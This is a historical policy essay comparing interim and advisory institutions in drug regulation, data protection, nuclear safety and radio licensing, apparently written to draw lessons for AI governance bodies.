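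The AMA's laboratory identified the poison and issued a public warning. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the product only because "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal basis for acting.

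Congress passed the bill in June 1938 and added a section that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) discusses a "tragedy narrative" in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with regulation. The 1938 Act only partly fits this narrative, because Congress would probably have passed a law without the deaths. The deaths brought the law forward and changed its rules on new drugs. Since the new section was not already in the bill, the Act is evidence against the view that disasters usually determine when a law passes and earlier preparation determines what it contains.

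When an American company applied to sell thalidomide, the safety requirement let Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, withhold approval because the company had not provided enough evidence of safety. Wilson thought no control system of the time was likely to have stopped thalidomide, since nobody was looking for birth defects. But Kelsey's decision suggests a regulator could keep a dangerous drug off the market without knowing exactly what was wrong with it.

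Most Americans first learned of this from a Washington Post story on 15 July 1962, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Congress already had a bill to amend the 1938 Act, after Senator Estes Kefauver led hearings on the drug industry. It passed the amendments that October, requiring companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

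So Congress took about three months after the story, but it was strengthening a 24-year-old system, while Britain was starting from almost nothing. A fairer comparison is with the first American law to require safety evidence, which took five years from the first bill. Britain took five and a half years from Cohen's report to the Medicines Act. The two cases are still not quite alike, because the American disaster came near the end of that process and the British one came before Britain's began, but by this comparison Parliament wasn't unusually slow.

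### Cause of the delay, or cover for it?

Some evidence suggests that the committee delayed the law. Ministers mentioned the voluntary scheme when they turned down Emery's bill and when they explained why the government had not introduced its own. Because companies obeyed the scheme, the problem also became less urgent. Without it, any new drug that harmed patients after 1962 would have reminded Parliament that nobody was checking new drugs.

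But much of the delay had other causes. Robinson said in 1968 that the legislation had been "gestating for a good 10 years", so work on it began before thalidomide's withdrawal and well before the committee existed. In May 1963 he complained that the health ministry had had a working party's report on new legislation for almost a year (Hansard, 1963). Officials then had to replace parts of many older acts, while a separate inquiry examined the drug industry.

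Almost three years also passed between the Act and the first licences. Supporters of interim bodies would have predicted a short gap, since trained staff and a working review process were already in place. The Act's new duties, especially on factories and old products, may explain why the gap was still long. The committee could no longer reduce demand for a statute that Parliament had already passed, although its work probably made the wait easier to accept.

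Historians differ in emphasis. The article on Primodos stresses that reform took a decade to come into effect and that the industry's interests influenced the review of old drugs. *Orphans in the Market* presents the voluntary scheme and the Act as stages in a fairly continuous, cooperative system, and notes that participants in American debates about slow drug approvals spoke well of the British approach. Neither account estimates when Parliament would have acted without the committee.

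Anderson (2016), in *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, gives a reason to be careful with claims about what might have happened. Many of the early histories were written by doctors who had helped to build the new system, and Anderson found their accounts selective. One supposed missed opportunity was a parliamentary committee's 1914 proposal for a drug regulator, which the government abandoned when war broke out. Anderson doubts that acting on this and other early warnings would have entirely prevented the thalidomide disaster. The episode also shows that Britain could go for decades without a general licensing law even when there was no voluntary committee that might have delayed one.

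The committee most likely mainly filled an existing delay, and perhaps lengthened it by a year or two. If Robinson had come into office with no scheme in place, he might have pushed a licensing bill through by 1966. That bill would probably have drawn less on experience and relied more on formal procedure. Patients would also have had no general check on new drugs in 1964 and 1965, when the committee was in fact reviewing them.

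## Data protection: did early principles become a floor or a ceiling?

The Medicines Act required much more of companies than the voluntary scheme before it. Data protection is a more mixed case, because several countries started from similar principles in the 1970s and ended up with very different laws. Early principles are a floor if later laws keep them and add to them, and a ceiling if later laws add nothing or fall short.

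### Five principles from 1973

In 1972 the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) appointed a committee to study the harm that computerised records might do. Its members included computer specialists, state legislators, managers of social services and a union official. Most of them didn't think the matter was urgent at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. Their report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, came out in July 1973 and asked Congress for a code of "fair information practice" based on five principles:

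- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what information a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using or sharing their information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Any organisation that creates, keeps, uses or shares personal records must make sure that they are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

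The committee meant these principles as a floor. It called its detailed safeguards minimum standards and wanted existing laws to stay in force wherever they gave more protection. The code would have covered every automated system of personal records, public or private, with civil and criminal penalties. The committee urged state governments and private organisations to adopt the safeguards voluntarily until Congress passed the code.

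The committee was more modest about enforcement, proposing that people enforce the code mainly by suing. It considered a federal agency that would license or register record systems, but doubted that the country needed one or that the public would support it.

### How the private sector dropped out of the Privacy Act

The Senate bill that followed in 1974 was stricter than the committee's plan, because it covered both government and private organisations and put them under a strong regulator. By September the bill applied mainly to federal agencies, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974). A commission without regulatory powers had replaced the regulator, and one of its tasks was to study whether the law should cover other organisations.

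The senators said they lacked the time and evidence to write rules for private companies. The American Civil Liberties Union had asked for full coverage, pointing out that the five largest credit-reporting companies kept files on 54 million people. Alan Westin, who had directed a national study of computer databanks, thought it impractical to regulate tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind. Business groups mostly opposed full coverage because of the cost, but most supported a study or at least didn't oppose one.

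Congress had more than 100 privacy bills before it, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations expected the new commission to make many of them unnecessary by persuading agencies and industries to adopt their own practices. It is usually hard to prove that an interim institution displaced legislation, but here legislators described this effect in advance as a benefit. They also expected the commission to help draft other bills, and left open giving it regulatory powers later.

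Westin warned the senators that delay would let organisations build large data systems without privacy in mind. Those systems would be expensive to change later, which is a form of lock-in.

Congress passed the Privacy Act that December and reduced the commission again, to a temporary body that would study and report. The Act still governs how federal agencies use personal information (Stuessy, 2023, *The Privacy Act of 1974*). The five principles were a floor for those agencies, because Congress expanded them to eight, adding limits on what an agency may collect and making it accountable for its practices. The Act did almost nothing to regulate private companies.

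### The study commission's answer

The temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission advised Congress not to extend the Privacy Act to the private sector in its July 1977 report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society*. Its members thought that customers who understood a company's practices could put pressure on it by going elsewhere. They also feared that uniform rules for every organisation would give the government an unprecedented role in monitoring the flow of information.

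Another reason was that the Act needed repair. It covered only records that an agency retrieved by a person's name, number or other identifier. An official who searched a computer for everyone with certain characteristics could find the same people without triggering the Act's protections. A law for companies could have avoided this flaw, so the flaw was a poor reason not to write one.

The commission also had evidence against the cost argument. In 1974 the White House budget office predicted that agencies would spend $100 million to start up and $200–300 million a year after that. It later estimated that they had spent about $29 million to start up and $37 million in the first year. Companies' costs could have been quite different, but the overestimate should have made Congress more sceptical of businesses' forecasts.

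The Privacy Protection Study Commission accepted self-regulation for mailing lists and most employment records, but it wanted legal duties for most of its recommendations because it expected voluntary compliance to be "too uneven to be dependable". It proposed separate rules for credit, banking, insurance and medical records, and would have let states go further than federal law. It also wanted a permanent privacy body, though that body could have enforced rules only against federal agencies.

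Willis Ware, who had chaired the 1973 committee and also sat on the commission, wrote while the commission was still at work that its monthly hearings had led many companies to make voluntary efforts (*Privacy Issues and the Private Sector*, 1976). The commission closed in 1977 (Department of Justice, *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*), so no official body had the job of pressing Congress to adopt its plan.

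Congress passed separate laws instead. A 1978 law restricted the government's access to bank records after the Supreme Court ruled that customers had no constitutional protection for them. A 1988 law protected video rental records after a newspaper published a list of films that a Supreme Court nominee had rented. Both fit the view that outside events decide when legislators act, and neither led to a general law.

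### The same principles as an international text

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted privacy guidelines in September 1980. Their eight principles cover limits on collection, data quality, stated purposes, limits on use, security, openness, people's rights over their data, and accountability. The guidelines apply to governments and companies but are not legally binding.

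The OECD guidelines set both a floor and a ceiling. The OECD called them "minimum standards" that countries could supplement, but it also asked governments to avoid privacy laws that obstructed the flow of data between countries more than protecting privacy required. Sweden, West Germany and France had already passed data protection laws, and American officials and companies worried that such laws would become trade barriers.

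The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, opened a binding treaty for signature four months later. Its principles were similar to those in the OECD Guidelines, but countries that joined had to put them into national law. They also agreed not to block data transfers to one another on privacy grounds alone, but made no such promise to countries outside the treaty. The United States accepted the OECD Guidelines but did not join the treaty. Because the principles were so similar, they can't explain why American companies ended up with weaker duties than European ones.

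### Self-regulation on the internet

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, began studying online privacy in 1995 and at first preferred self-regulation. In its 1998 survey, 92% of the commercial websites sampled collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed one within months. The FTC gave the rest of the industry more time to regulate itself.

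A university survey the next year found that more sites had privacy notices, but only 10% mentioned all four of the FTC's principles at the time: notice, choice, access and security. Most commissioners still recommended waiting. Commissioner Sheila Anthony supported the FTC's 1999 report but thought the time might be right for a federal law with minimum standards.

In 2000 the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask for a general law on consumer websites. They based the request on another survey, published in the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). It found that 88% of the sampled sites had posted some kind of privacy disclosure. But of the sampled sites that collected personal information, only 20% at least partly met all four principles, compared with 42% among the most popular sites. Industry had also set up "seal" programmes, which checked that members followed certain practices, but only 8% of the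 sampled sites displayed a seal.

In *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*, Swindle (2000), one of the two dissenting commissioners, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the request an unwarranted reversal. The dissenters pointed to recent improvements in self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*. The Commerce Secretary also questioned the need for a law. The dissenters had a point about the trend, since the share of sites covering all four principles had roughly doubled in a year, but four in five sites still did not cover all four.

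Several members of Congress introduced bills, but none became a general law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request and promised to enforce existing laws more actively. Self-regulation probably delayed the FTC's request by a year or two. Whether it also delayed a statute is much less clear, since Congress didn't act even after the agency declared self-regulation insufficient.

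The law the FTC proposed in 2000 was also narrower than the 1973 code. It would have required websites to tell people what they collected and to offer choices about further uses, but the FTC's four principles did not limit how much a site could collect. Congress had limited collection by federal agencies in 1974, but companies still had no general law. Under the proposal, a site could have collected far more than it needed, as long as it explained this clearly.

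### American law in late 2026

The United States still has no general federal privacy law for companies. A privacy expert quoted in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) called the chance of one passing by the end of the year "vanishingly small". Congress has failed to pass bills from 2022 and 2024, and House Republicans introduced another, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. The 2022 bill would have limited the data companies could collect, so the weaker proposal of 2000 did not permanently limit what Congress would consider.

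Much of the disagreement is now over whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling. Supporters of the SECURE Data Act say that 22 states have passed privacy laws and that companies need one national standard, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Critics object to federal pre-emption because it would remove stronger state protections. The bill's backers present it as an alternative to European regulation, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Both the 1973 committee and the 1977 commission had wanted to leave stronger laws in place.

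Meanwhile, states have continued to add rules. Quinlan reports that new general privacy laws will take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028, and that other states are tightening existing laws. These laws protect many Americans, but they create the differences between states that businesses now cite when they ask for federal pre-emption.

Even the part of the law that covers federal agencies is in dispute. On 3 December 2026, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) announced a bill to let Americans hold the administration accountable for how it handles their personal data.

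### Britain: two committees and a trade problem

Britain started with the private sector. The government asked a committee under Kenneth Younger, a former minister, to consider intrusions on privacy by private people and organisations, and refused to let it examine government. In 1972 the committee proposed ten principles for computers that held personal information. For example, organisations should collect the minimum they needed, limit how long they kept it, and take care when they recorded value judgements as computer codes. The committee wanted computer users to adopt the principles voluntarily.

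By 1975 the government had decided it needed a law covering both public and private computers. It appointed a second committee, under the scientist Sir Norman Lindop, to work out the details. In 1978 Lindop's committee recommended an independent authority that would write a legally binding code of practice for each kind of data user. The government lost the 1979 election without having introduced a bill, and its successor did not treat legislation as urgent.

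The new government changed its position largely because of trade. Britain signed the Council of Europe's treaty in 1981 but could not ratify it without a data protection law. If it did not ratify, other European countries could stop their companies from sending personal data to Britain. The government warned in a 1982 white paper that British firms could be at a disadvantage, and Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in July 1984.

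Younger's proposals became a floor for the Act, which went well beyond them. The Act turned eight data protection principles into law and covered government as well as companies. People gained a right to see computerised data about themselves and could claim compensation for some kinds of harm. A new Data Protection Registrar could refuse an organisation's registration or order it to comply. Lindop's plan was closer to a ceiling, and the Act fell short of it because the registrar could only encourage trade associations to write codes.

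The committees probably influenced the decision that Britain needed a law more than the law's date or wording. Parliament passed the Act twelve years after Younger's report and six after Lindop's, once there was a commercial reason to do so. The Act's principles are also closer to the treaty's wording than to Younger's. However, the treaty's drafters used ideas that Younger's committee and others had already made familiar, so some of the committee's work may have reached the Act through the treaty.

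### Canada: a voluntary code inside a statute

Canada copied a voluntary privacy code into law almost unchanged. Companies, consumer groups and government officials wrote the code through the Canadian Standards Association, which published it in 1996. Its ten principles drew on the OECD Guidelines. In 2000 Parliament passed the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act and put the principles in a schedule. The first principle is still numbered 4.1 because the principles were section 4 of the code.

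The Act requires organisations to comply with the schedule but adds that the word "should" there "indicates a recommendation and does not impose an obligation". The rules on how long a company may keep data show the effect:

| Wording of the clause | In the 1996 code | In the 2000 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations "shall" keep data only as long as their purpose requires | Requirement for organisations that adopted the code | Legal duty |
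| Unneeded data "should be destroyed, erased, or made anonymous" | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| Guidelines on keeping data "should include minimum and maximum retention periods" | Recommendation | Recommendation |

The second row matters less than it seems, because a company that keeps data it no longer needs already breaks the duty in the first. The third row leaves a gap, because a company can decide not to set a maximum period in advance, and a customer then has to argue about whether the company still needed the data. Drafters of a voluntary code have good reasons to write "should", since it helps get reluctant companies to agree. Parliament kept those compromises when it copied the text.

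The statute also added protections. Even with a customer's consent, companies may collect, use or disclose data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The code's explanatory notes had listed loose examples of when a company could handle data without consent or refuse people access to their data. Parliament left out those notes and wrote its own exceptions.

Enforcement was weaker, because the federal Privacy Commissioner could investigate a complaint and publish findings but could not order a company to change its practices. The complainant or the commissioner had to go to the Federal Court to get an order or damages. A bill to replace the schedule with ordinary statutory duties and let the commissioner issue orders lapsed in January 2025. In Canada, the code was a floor on what companies had to do, but some of its weak wording lasted for decades.

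The law came quickly partly because a finished text was available. The EU also created pressure with a 1995 directive that restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The European Commission approved the Canadian law in December 2001. It is hard to say whether the code would have become law in four years without that pressure, but without the code, a government in a hurry would have had to write or copy something else.

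### The EU: an advisory body gains power

The same 1995 directive created the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the member states' data protection authorities to advise on how to apply the directive. The Working Party could not compel a company or a national authority to do anything, but its members could enforce the law in their own countries. It was therefore an interim institution only at the European level, where binding coordination was missing.

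On 25 May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and the European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party. At its first meeting, the Board endorsed 16 of the Working Party's guidelines and related documents on the GDPR, including those on consent, data breaches and automated decisions. It also elected the Working Party's last chair, Andrea Jelinek, as its own.

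The endorsed guidelines remained soft law, however. The Board's new power was to issue binding decisions when national authorities disagreed about a case. In 2021, for example, the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to tell users enough about how it handled their data. Other authorities objected, the Board told the Irish authority to reconsider the amount, and the fine rose to €225 million. In 2023 the Board ordered the same authority to fine Meta over data transfers to the United States. The Irish authority had not planned a fine, but after the order it imposed one of €1.2 billion.

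Years of cooperation in an advisory body evidently did not make these regulators too gentle, contrary to what critics of interim bodies would expect. But most of them had worked under binding national laws for years, unlike staff at AISI or CAISI. The guidelines made it easier to start enforcing the GDPR, but the Working Party wrote them after EU legislators had adopted the law in 2016, so they are not evidence that the advisory body caused legislators to pass it.

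### What made the difference

Foreign pressure probably explains most of the difference in timing. Britain and Canada passed laws when their companies risked losing access to European data. The United States faced the same EU directive but negotiated a voluntary arrangement called Safe Harbor in 2000. American companies could receive European data if they publicly promised to follow privacy principles, and the FTC could act against those that broke their promise. This removed much of the trade pressure for a general American law. The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement in 2015, and the two sides negotiated replacements rather than waiting for Congress to legislate.

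The scope of the first law mattered too. British and Canadian companies already had general legal duties when later governments considered making them stricter. In the United States, each new attempt at a general federal law had to overcome companies' opposition to having such duties at all and, after states began to pass their own laws, opposition to federal pre-emption as well. The most important decision in the American case was to leave the private sector out of the 1974 Act, which looked at the time like a short delay for research.

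A permanent authority made it easier to build on the early text. Britain's registrar and the EU's Board could report gaps and press for more, while the American study commission closed as soon as it finished its report. The FTC took up the subject almost twenty years later. But an authority can't do much without the support of legislators, as the FTC discovered in 2000.

Voluntary wording became a ceiling mainly where legislators copied it without deciding which recommendations should become duties. Canada's "should" clauses are the clearest example. The American outcome had a different cause. The 1973 committee had asked for binding rules and penalties, and its principles were strong enough to support a general law, but Congress never applied them to most companies.

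## Nuclear safety: what can advice without power achieve?

While no American authority had general power over how companies used personal data, nuclear power had a powerful regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress had also told the AEC to build up the industry. The AEC's safety advisers could object to a reactor but could not stop the AEC from approving it, so their influence is a good test of whether advice can restrain an authority that wants the technology to succeed.

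### An agency with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The government owned every reactor until a 1954 law opened the field to private companies. The AEC then had to both encourage and license those companies. Some members of Congress had considered using two agencies, but there were too few reactor specialists to staff both, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written at the agency that later took over nuclear regulation. In early 1955 Willard Libby, one of the AEC's five commissioners, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

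The AEC had safety advisers well before it had private reactors to license. In June 1947 it set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a group of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and include equipment to prevent it. Its members then looked for a worse plausible accident that the designers had missed, and judged the analysis inadequate if they found one. One engineer, who thought that safeguards should come from experience rather than theory, resigned after the first meeting. But nobody had much experience with reactors, and waiting to learn from accidents near cities would have put many people in danger.

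Some of Teller's friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". The AEC valued the group's frankness, but the commissioners themselves decided how to weigh safety against the rest of the reactor programme. In 1953 the AEC formed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards by merging the group with a second panel, which studied reactor sites.

Two years later the AEC's general counsel gave the committee's strict criteria much of the credit for the agency's good safety record. However, the reactors behind that record belonged to the government, which could put most of them in remote places. Private electricity companies had reasons to build closer to their customers.

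### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, which the company later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a type that turns uranium into new fuel as it runs. It was cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Engineers had little experience with such reactors, and in November 1955 the core of a much smaller experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test.

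On 6 June the safeguards committee told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It had not found the design unsafe, but it wanted evidence that the nuclear reaction would weaken as the reactor heated up, and that the building could contain the effects of a meltdown. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95% confident that further experiments would settle these doubts, but some of his colleagues were only 50% confident. Brooks worried more about having no prototype, because he thought new technologies always produced surprises and even an apparently trivial detail could affect safety.

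The public learned of these doubts because one commissioner disclosed them. In late June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August, although the company did not yet have a permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the committee's conclusions into the subcommittee's record while arguing for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. The AEC sent Anderson the full letter but asked him to keep it confidential, and the Joint Committee sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, but the AEC refused.

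In early August the commissioners approved a construction permit by three votes to one. Murray voted against it, and the others decided not to mention the split vote in their press release. The permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it until it had resolved the safety problems. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not normally issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he supported this one because waiting might delay an important programme.

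The AEC did not entirely ignore its advisers. The company had agreed to do many of the tests they wanted, and the AEC planned to expand its own research on breeder reactors. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told members that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice. But the permit probably made it harder for the AEC to refuse approval later, since by then the company would have paid for a reactor. The secrecy also kept people near the site from challenging the AEC's reasoning before it decided.

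Three trade unions challenged the permit at the end of August, and the AEC released the committee's letter in October. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, discusses the appeals court ruling that set the permit aside. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The justices upheld the AEC's practice of issuing a construction permit before deciding on an operating licence, but did not settle the safety questions.

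The committee had some influence on how the reactor started up. In 1956 it had asked for a gradual start, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) reviewed a request to run the plant at no more than 1 megawatt of heat. Some of the fuel still melted on 5 October 1966, but nobody was hurt. A loose piece of metal had blocked the flow of sodium, much the kind of surprise that Brooks had expected. The committee returned to the accident in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), which reviewed plans for a restart.

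### What Congress gave the committee

After the permit, Anderson considered three changes: holding a public hearing on every reactor, publishing the safeguards committee's reports, and separating regulation from promotion. The AEC opposed making any of them law. Its officials argued that advisers would be less candid if outsiders could read their reports, that compulsory hearings would slow licensing, and that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit specialists.

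Anderson won the first two by attaching them to a bill the AEC wanted. Companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from the cost of a serious accident. An AEC study estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill up to 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion of property damage, far more than private insurers would cover. The Price–Anderson Act of September 1957 provided up to $500 million of government cover per accident and limited companies' liability. It also established the safeguards committee in law, required the committee to review every application for a power or test reactor, and made the committee's reports public.

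By November the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was reporting under the new law. Its *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957) covered a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio. But the committee still had no veto. Representative Chet Holifield had proposed that an unfavourable report should block an AEC licence, and the House overwhelmingly rejected this. The AEC could still overrule its advisers, but the public would now find out if it did.

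Advice restrained the AEC mainly when someone with power over the agency used it. The committee's letter did not stop the permit, but it gave Anderson evidence for an investigation. In December 1956, before the law passed, the AEC decided to announce proposed permits in advance and publish its staff's reasoning. Mazuzan and Walker think the AEC would probably have kept its old procedures without the congressional investigation. If Murray had kept quiet, the letter might have had little effect outside the AEC.

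Separating regulation from promotion took much longer. David Toll, who wrote the Joint Committee's 1957 study, thought the case for a single agency would weaken once nuclear power was commercial. In 1961 the AEC put its regulatory staff under a director who reported to the commissioners, but the commissioners still had to promote the industry. Congress abolished the AEC with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, 18 years after Anderson raised the idea. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and another agency took over development. By then the AEC had lost credibility in several safety disputes, and the 1973 oil embargo had made energy research urgent, so the safeguards committee was at most a small part of the reason for the AEC's abolition. NRC's *ACRS History* records that the committee moved to the new agency intact.

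### Radiation limits before and after they became law

Lock-in is simpler to test with radiation limits because they are numbers. If early standards are hard to change, the first limit for workers should have lasted even as scientists learned more about radiation's dangers.

In 1929 four American professional societies and several makers of X-ray equipment formed the Advisory Committee on X-Ray and Radium Protection. An international congress had set up a similar committee the year before. Neither had legal authority. The physicist Lauriston Taylor chaired the American committee and represented the United States on the international one, and his presence on both helped keep their advice similar. The two committees are now the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements and the International Commission on Radiological Protection.

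The committees based their first limits, in 1934, on a 1925 proposal that workers receive no more each month than a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin (Inkret, Meinhold and Taschner, *Protection Standards*). NRC slides show the later calculation: dividing a skin-reddening dose of about 600 roentgens by 100, and then by 30 days, gives 0.2 roentgens a day. The international committee adopted that figure and the American one chose 0.1. The slides attribute the lower figure to Taylor's caution about uncertainty, whereas Mazuzan and Walker attribute it to rounding. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) dates the American limit to 1936.

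The table converts whole-body exposure limits to rem per year. The rem measures radiation's biological effect, and for X-rays and gamma rays one roentgen counts as one rem. The table converts daily and weekly limits using a six-day week and 50 working weeks a year.

| Advice | Calculation | Rem a year | When it became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 proposal | 600 ÷ 100 × 12 months | 72 | Remained advice in the US |
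| International committee, 1934 | 0.2 × 6 days × 50 weeks | 60 | Remained advice in the US |
| American committee, 1934 | 0.1 × 6 days × 50 weeks | 30 | Remained advice in the US |
| Both committees, after the war | 0.3 a week × 50 weeks | 15 | US: February 1957 |
| Both committees, 1956–58 | 5 a year on average | 5 | US: January 1961 |
| International committee, 1990 | 20 millisieverts a year on average ÷ 10 | 2 | EU: countries had to apply it by May 2000 |

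The voluntary limits remained open to revision. Between 1934 and 1958 the American committee cut its dose limit to a sixth of the original. Experiments on fruit flies had suggested that even small doses could damage reproductive cells, so after the war the committee stopped using the term "tolerance dose", which implied that doses below the limit were harmless. In the 1950s, public alarm over fallout from nuclear tests added to the pressure for lower limits.

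The law followed the advice, but slowly. The AEC had used the American committee's limits in its own operations since 1947, and it copied them when it wrote rules for private companies. Its first binding limit, 15 rem a year, took effect in February 1957, a month after the committee published a preliminary recommendation of 5 rem. For almost four years, the legal limit was three times as high as the committee's latest advice.

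The committee may have lowered the limit partly because employers could already meet it. It tried to avoid limits that would discourage people from using radiation, and Libby reassured Strauss in 1956 that "we now live within this new limit anyhow". But when the AEC proposed in 1959 to make the new limit legally binding, many commenters called the reduction unnecessary, and the AEC kept the new limit despite their objections.

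At first the limit of 5 rem a year was an average, and a worker with good exposure records could receive up to 12 rem in one year. The lifetime total could not exceed 5 rem for each year of age after 18, so a 30-year-old could have received up to 60 rem. OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure* reprints the American committee's 1975 advice, which set a planning limit of 5 rem in any one year but kept the age formula for the long-term total. The NRC later dropped that formula from its rules.

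American law still allows workers 5 rem a year, although the international committee reduced its recommended average to 2 in 1990. This apparent lock-in happened after the limit became law. The limit for the public fell from 0.5 rem a year in 1961 to 0.1 in the 1990s, so a legal limit could be tightened.

For about 50 years, American regulators have also required facilities to keep workers' doses below the limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle resembles the US National Academy of Sciences' 1956 advice to keep exposure as low as possible. According to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026), ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose even at levels where the effect is hard to measure.

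The NRC now wants to drop ALARA but keep its dose limits, McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. Facilities would instead have to take stricter precautions as doses approached the limits. The NRC's chairman said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. In late August the agency was still preparing to abandon the principle, Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

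The proposal followed a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the NRC to adopt "science-based radiation limits" as part of a plan to expand nuclear power. Evidently, even a separate regulator can come under pressure to help the industry grow. In the same order, he told the NRC to reduce the safeguards committee to the minimum needed for its statutory duties. He could not abolish those duties by order, so the statutory status that Congress gave the committee in 1957 still protects it.

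### The UN radiation committee and the test ban

The United Nations set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation in December 1955. The committee only collected and assessed evidence about radiation, much as the UN's scientific panel now does for AI, and had no power over nuclear testing.

Critics have claimed that the nuclear powers supported the committee to deflect calls for a test ban. The timing is consistent with that claim, since Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed an end to all nuclear tests in 1954, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the United Nations dates the first suggestions of a separate test-ban agreement to the same year. A long scientific study could have given governments an excuse to wait. But they also had a good reason to want a study, because scientists disagreed about how much harm low doses of radiation did.

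Even if the founders wanted a delay, the committee's findings could have helped the campaign for a ban. In the United States, a scientific review worked against Strauss. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study in 1955, convinced that the AEC was right about fallout. The academy agreed in 1956 that fallout from the tests so far was not a major health hazard, but it also warned that even small doses could cause genetic damage. The report increased public concern about radiation, and in a May 1957 poll 52% of Americans called fallout a real danger.

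The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, says the UN committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 laid the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The agency is part of the wider UN system and may give a fellow body too much credit. Still, the committee included scientists from both sides of the Cold War, so its findings were harder to dismiss as one government's propaganda. The three nuclear powers also paused their tests in late 1958, a few months after the first report, although the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

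The main dispute in the negotiations was how to check for cheating, which better evidence about fallout could not settle. Talks deadlocked over inspections in early 1963, according to the IAEA. In May, 34 US senators proposed a partial ban, and that August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests. Such tests usually released much less fallout and were harder to detect from abroad, so both the evidence about fallout and the dispute over inspections could explain the exception.

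The committee may have given governments an excuse to wait in the first few years, but it probably didn't cause most of the eight-year gap between its creation and the treaty, because governments would have disagreed over inspections anyway. A 1996 treaty would also ban underground tests, but it has not entered into force, and a preparatory commission still does the work of the organisation the treaty would create.

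## Telecommunications: what did temporary and advisory bodies hand on?

A body meant to be temporary can leave a lasting structure behind. In 1927 the US Congress gave the new Federal Radio Commission the main power to license radio stations, but only for one year. The commission kept that power for seven years, and the permanent regulator that replaced it in 1934 took over most of its law and its station assignments. In Europe, national telecoms regulators formed an informal group in 1997, and later attempts to replace it with a strong EU authority failed. Both cases look like lock-in, though other causes may explain much of what lasted.

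### A radio law written for ships

Nearby stations that broadcast on the same wavelength interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who uses which wavelength. American law was badly suited to this because Congress had passed the Radio Act of 1912 mainly for ships' telegraphs, before broadcasting to the public existed. The Act, reprinted in Lewis's *Radio Laws of the United States* (1931), required anyone transmitting across state lines to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, who granted it "upon application therefor". The Act limited licences to American citizens and companies but gave the Secretary no other general ground for refusing one.

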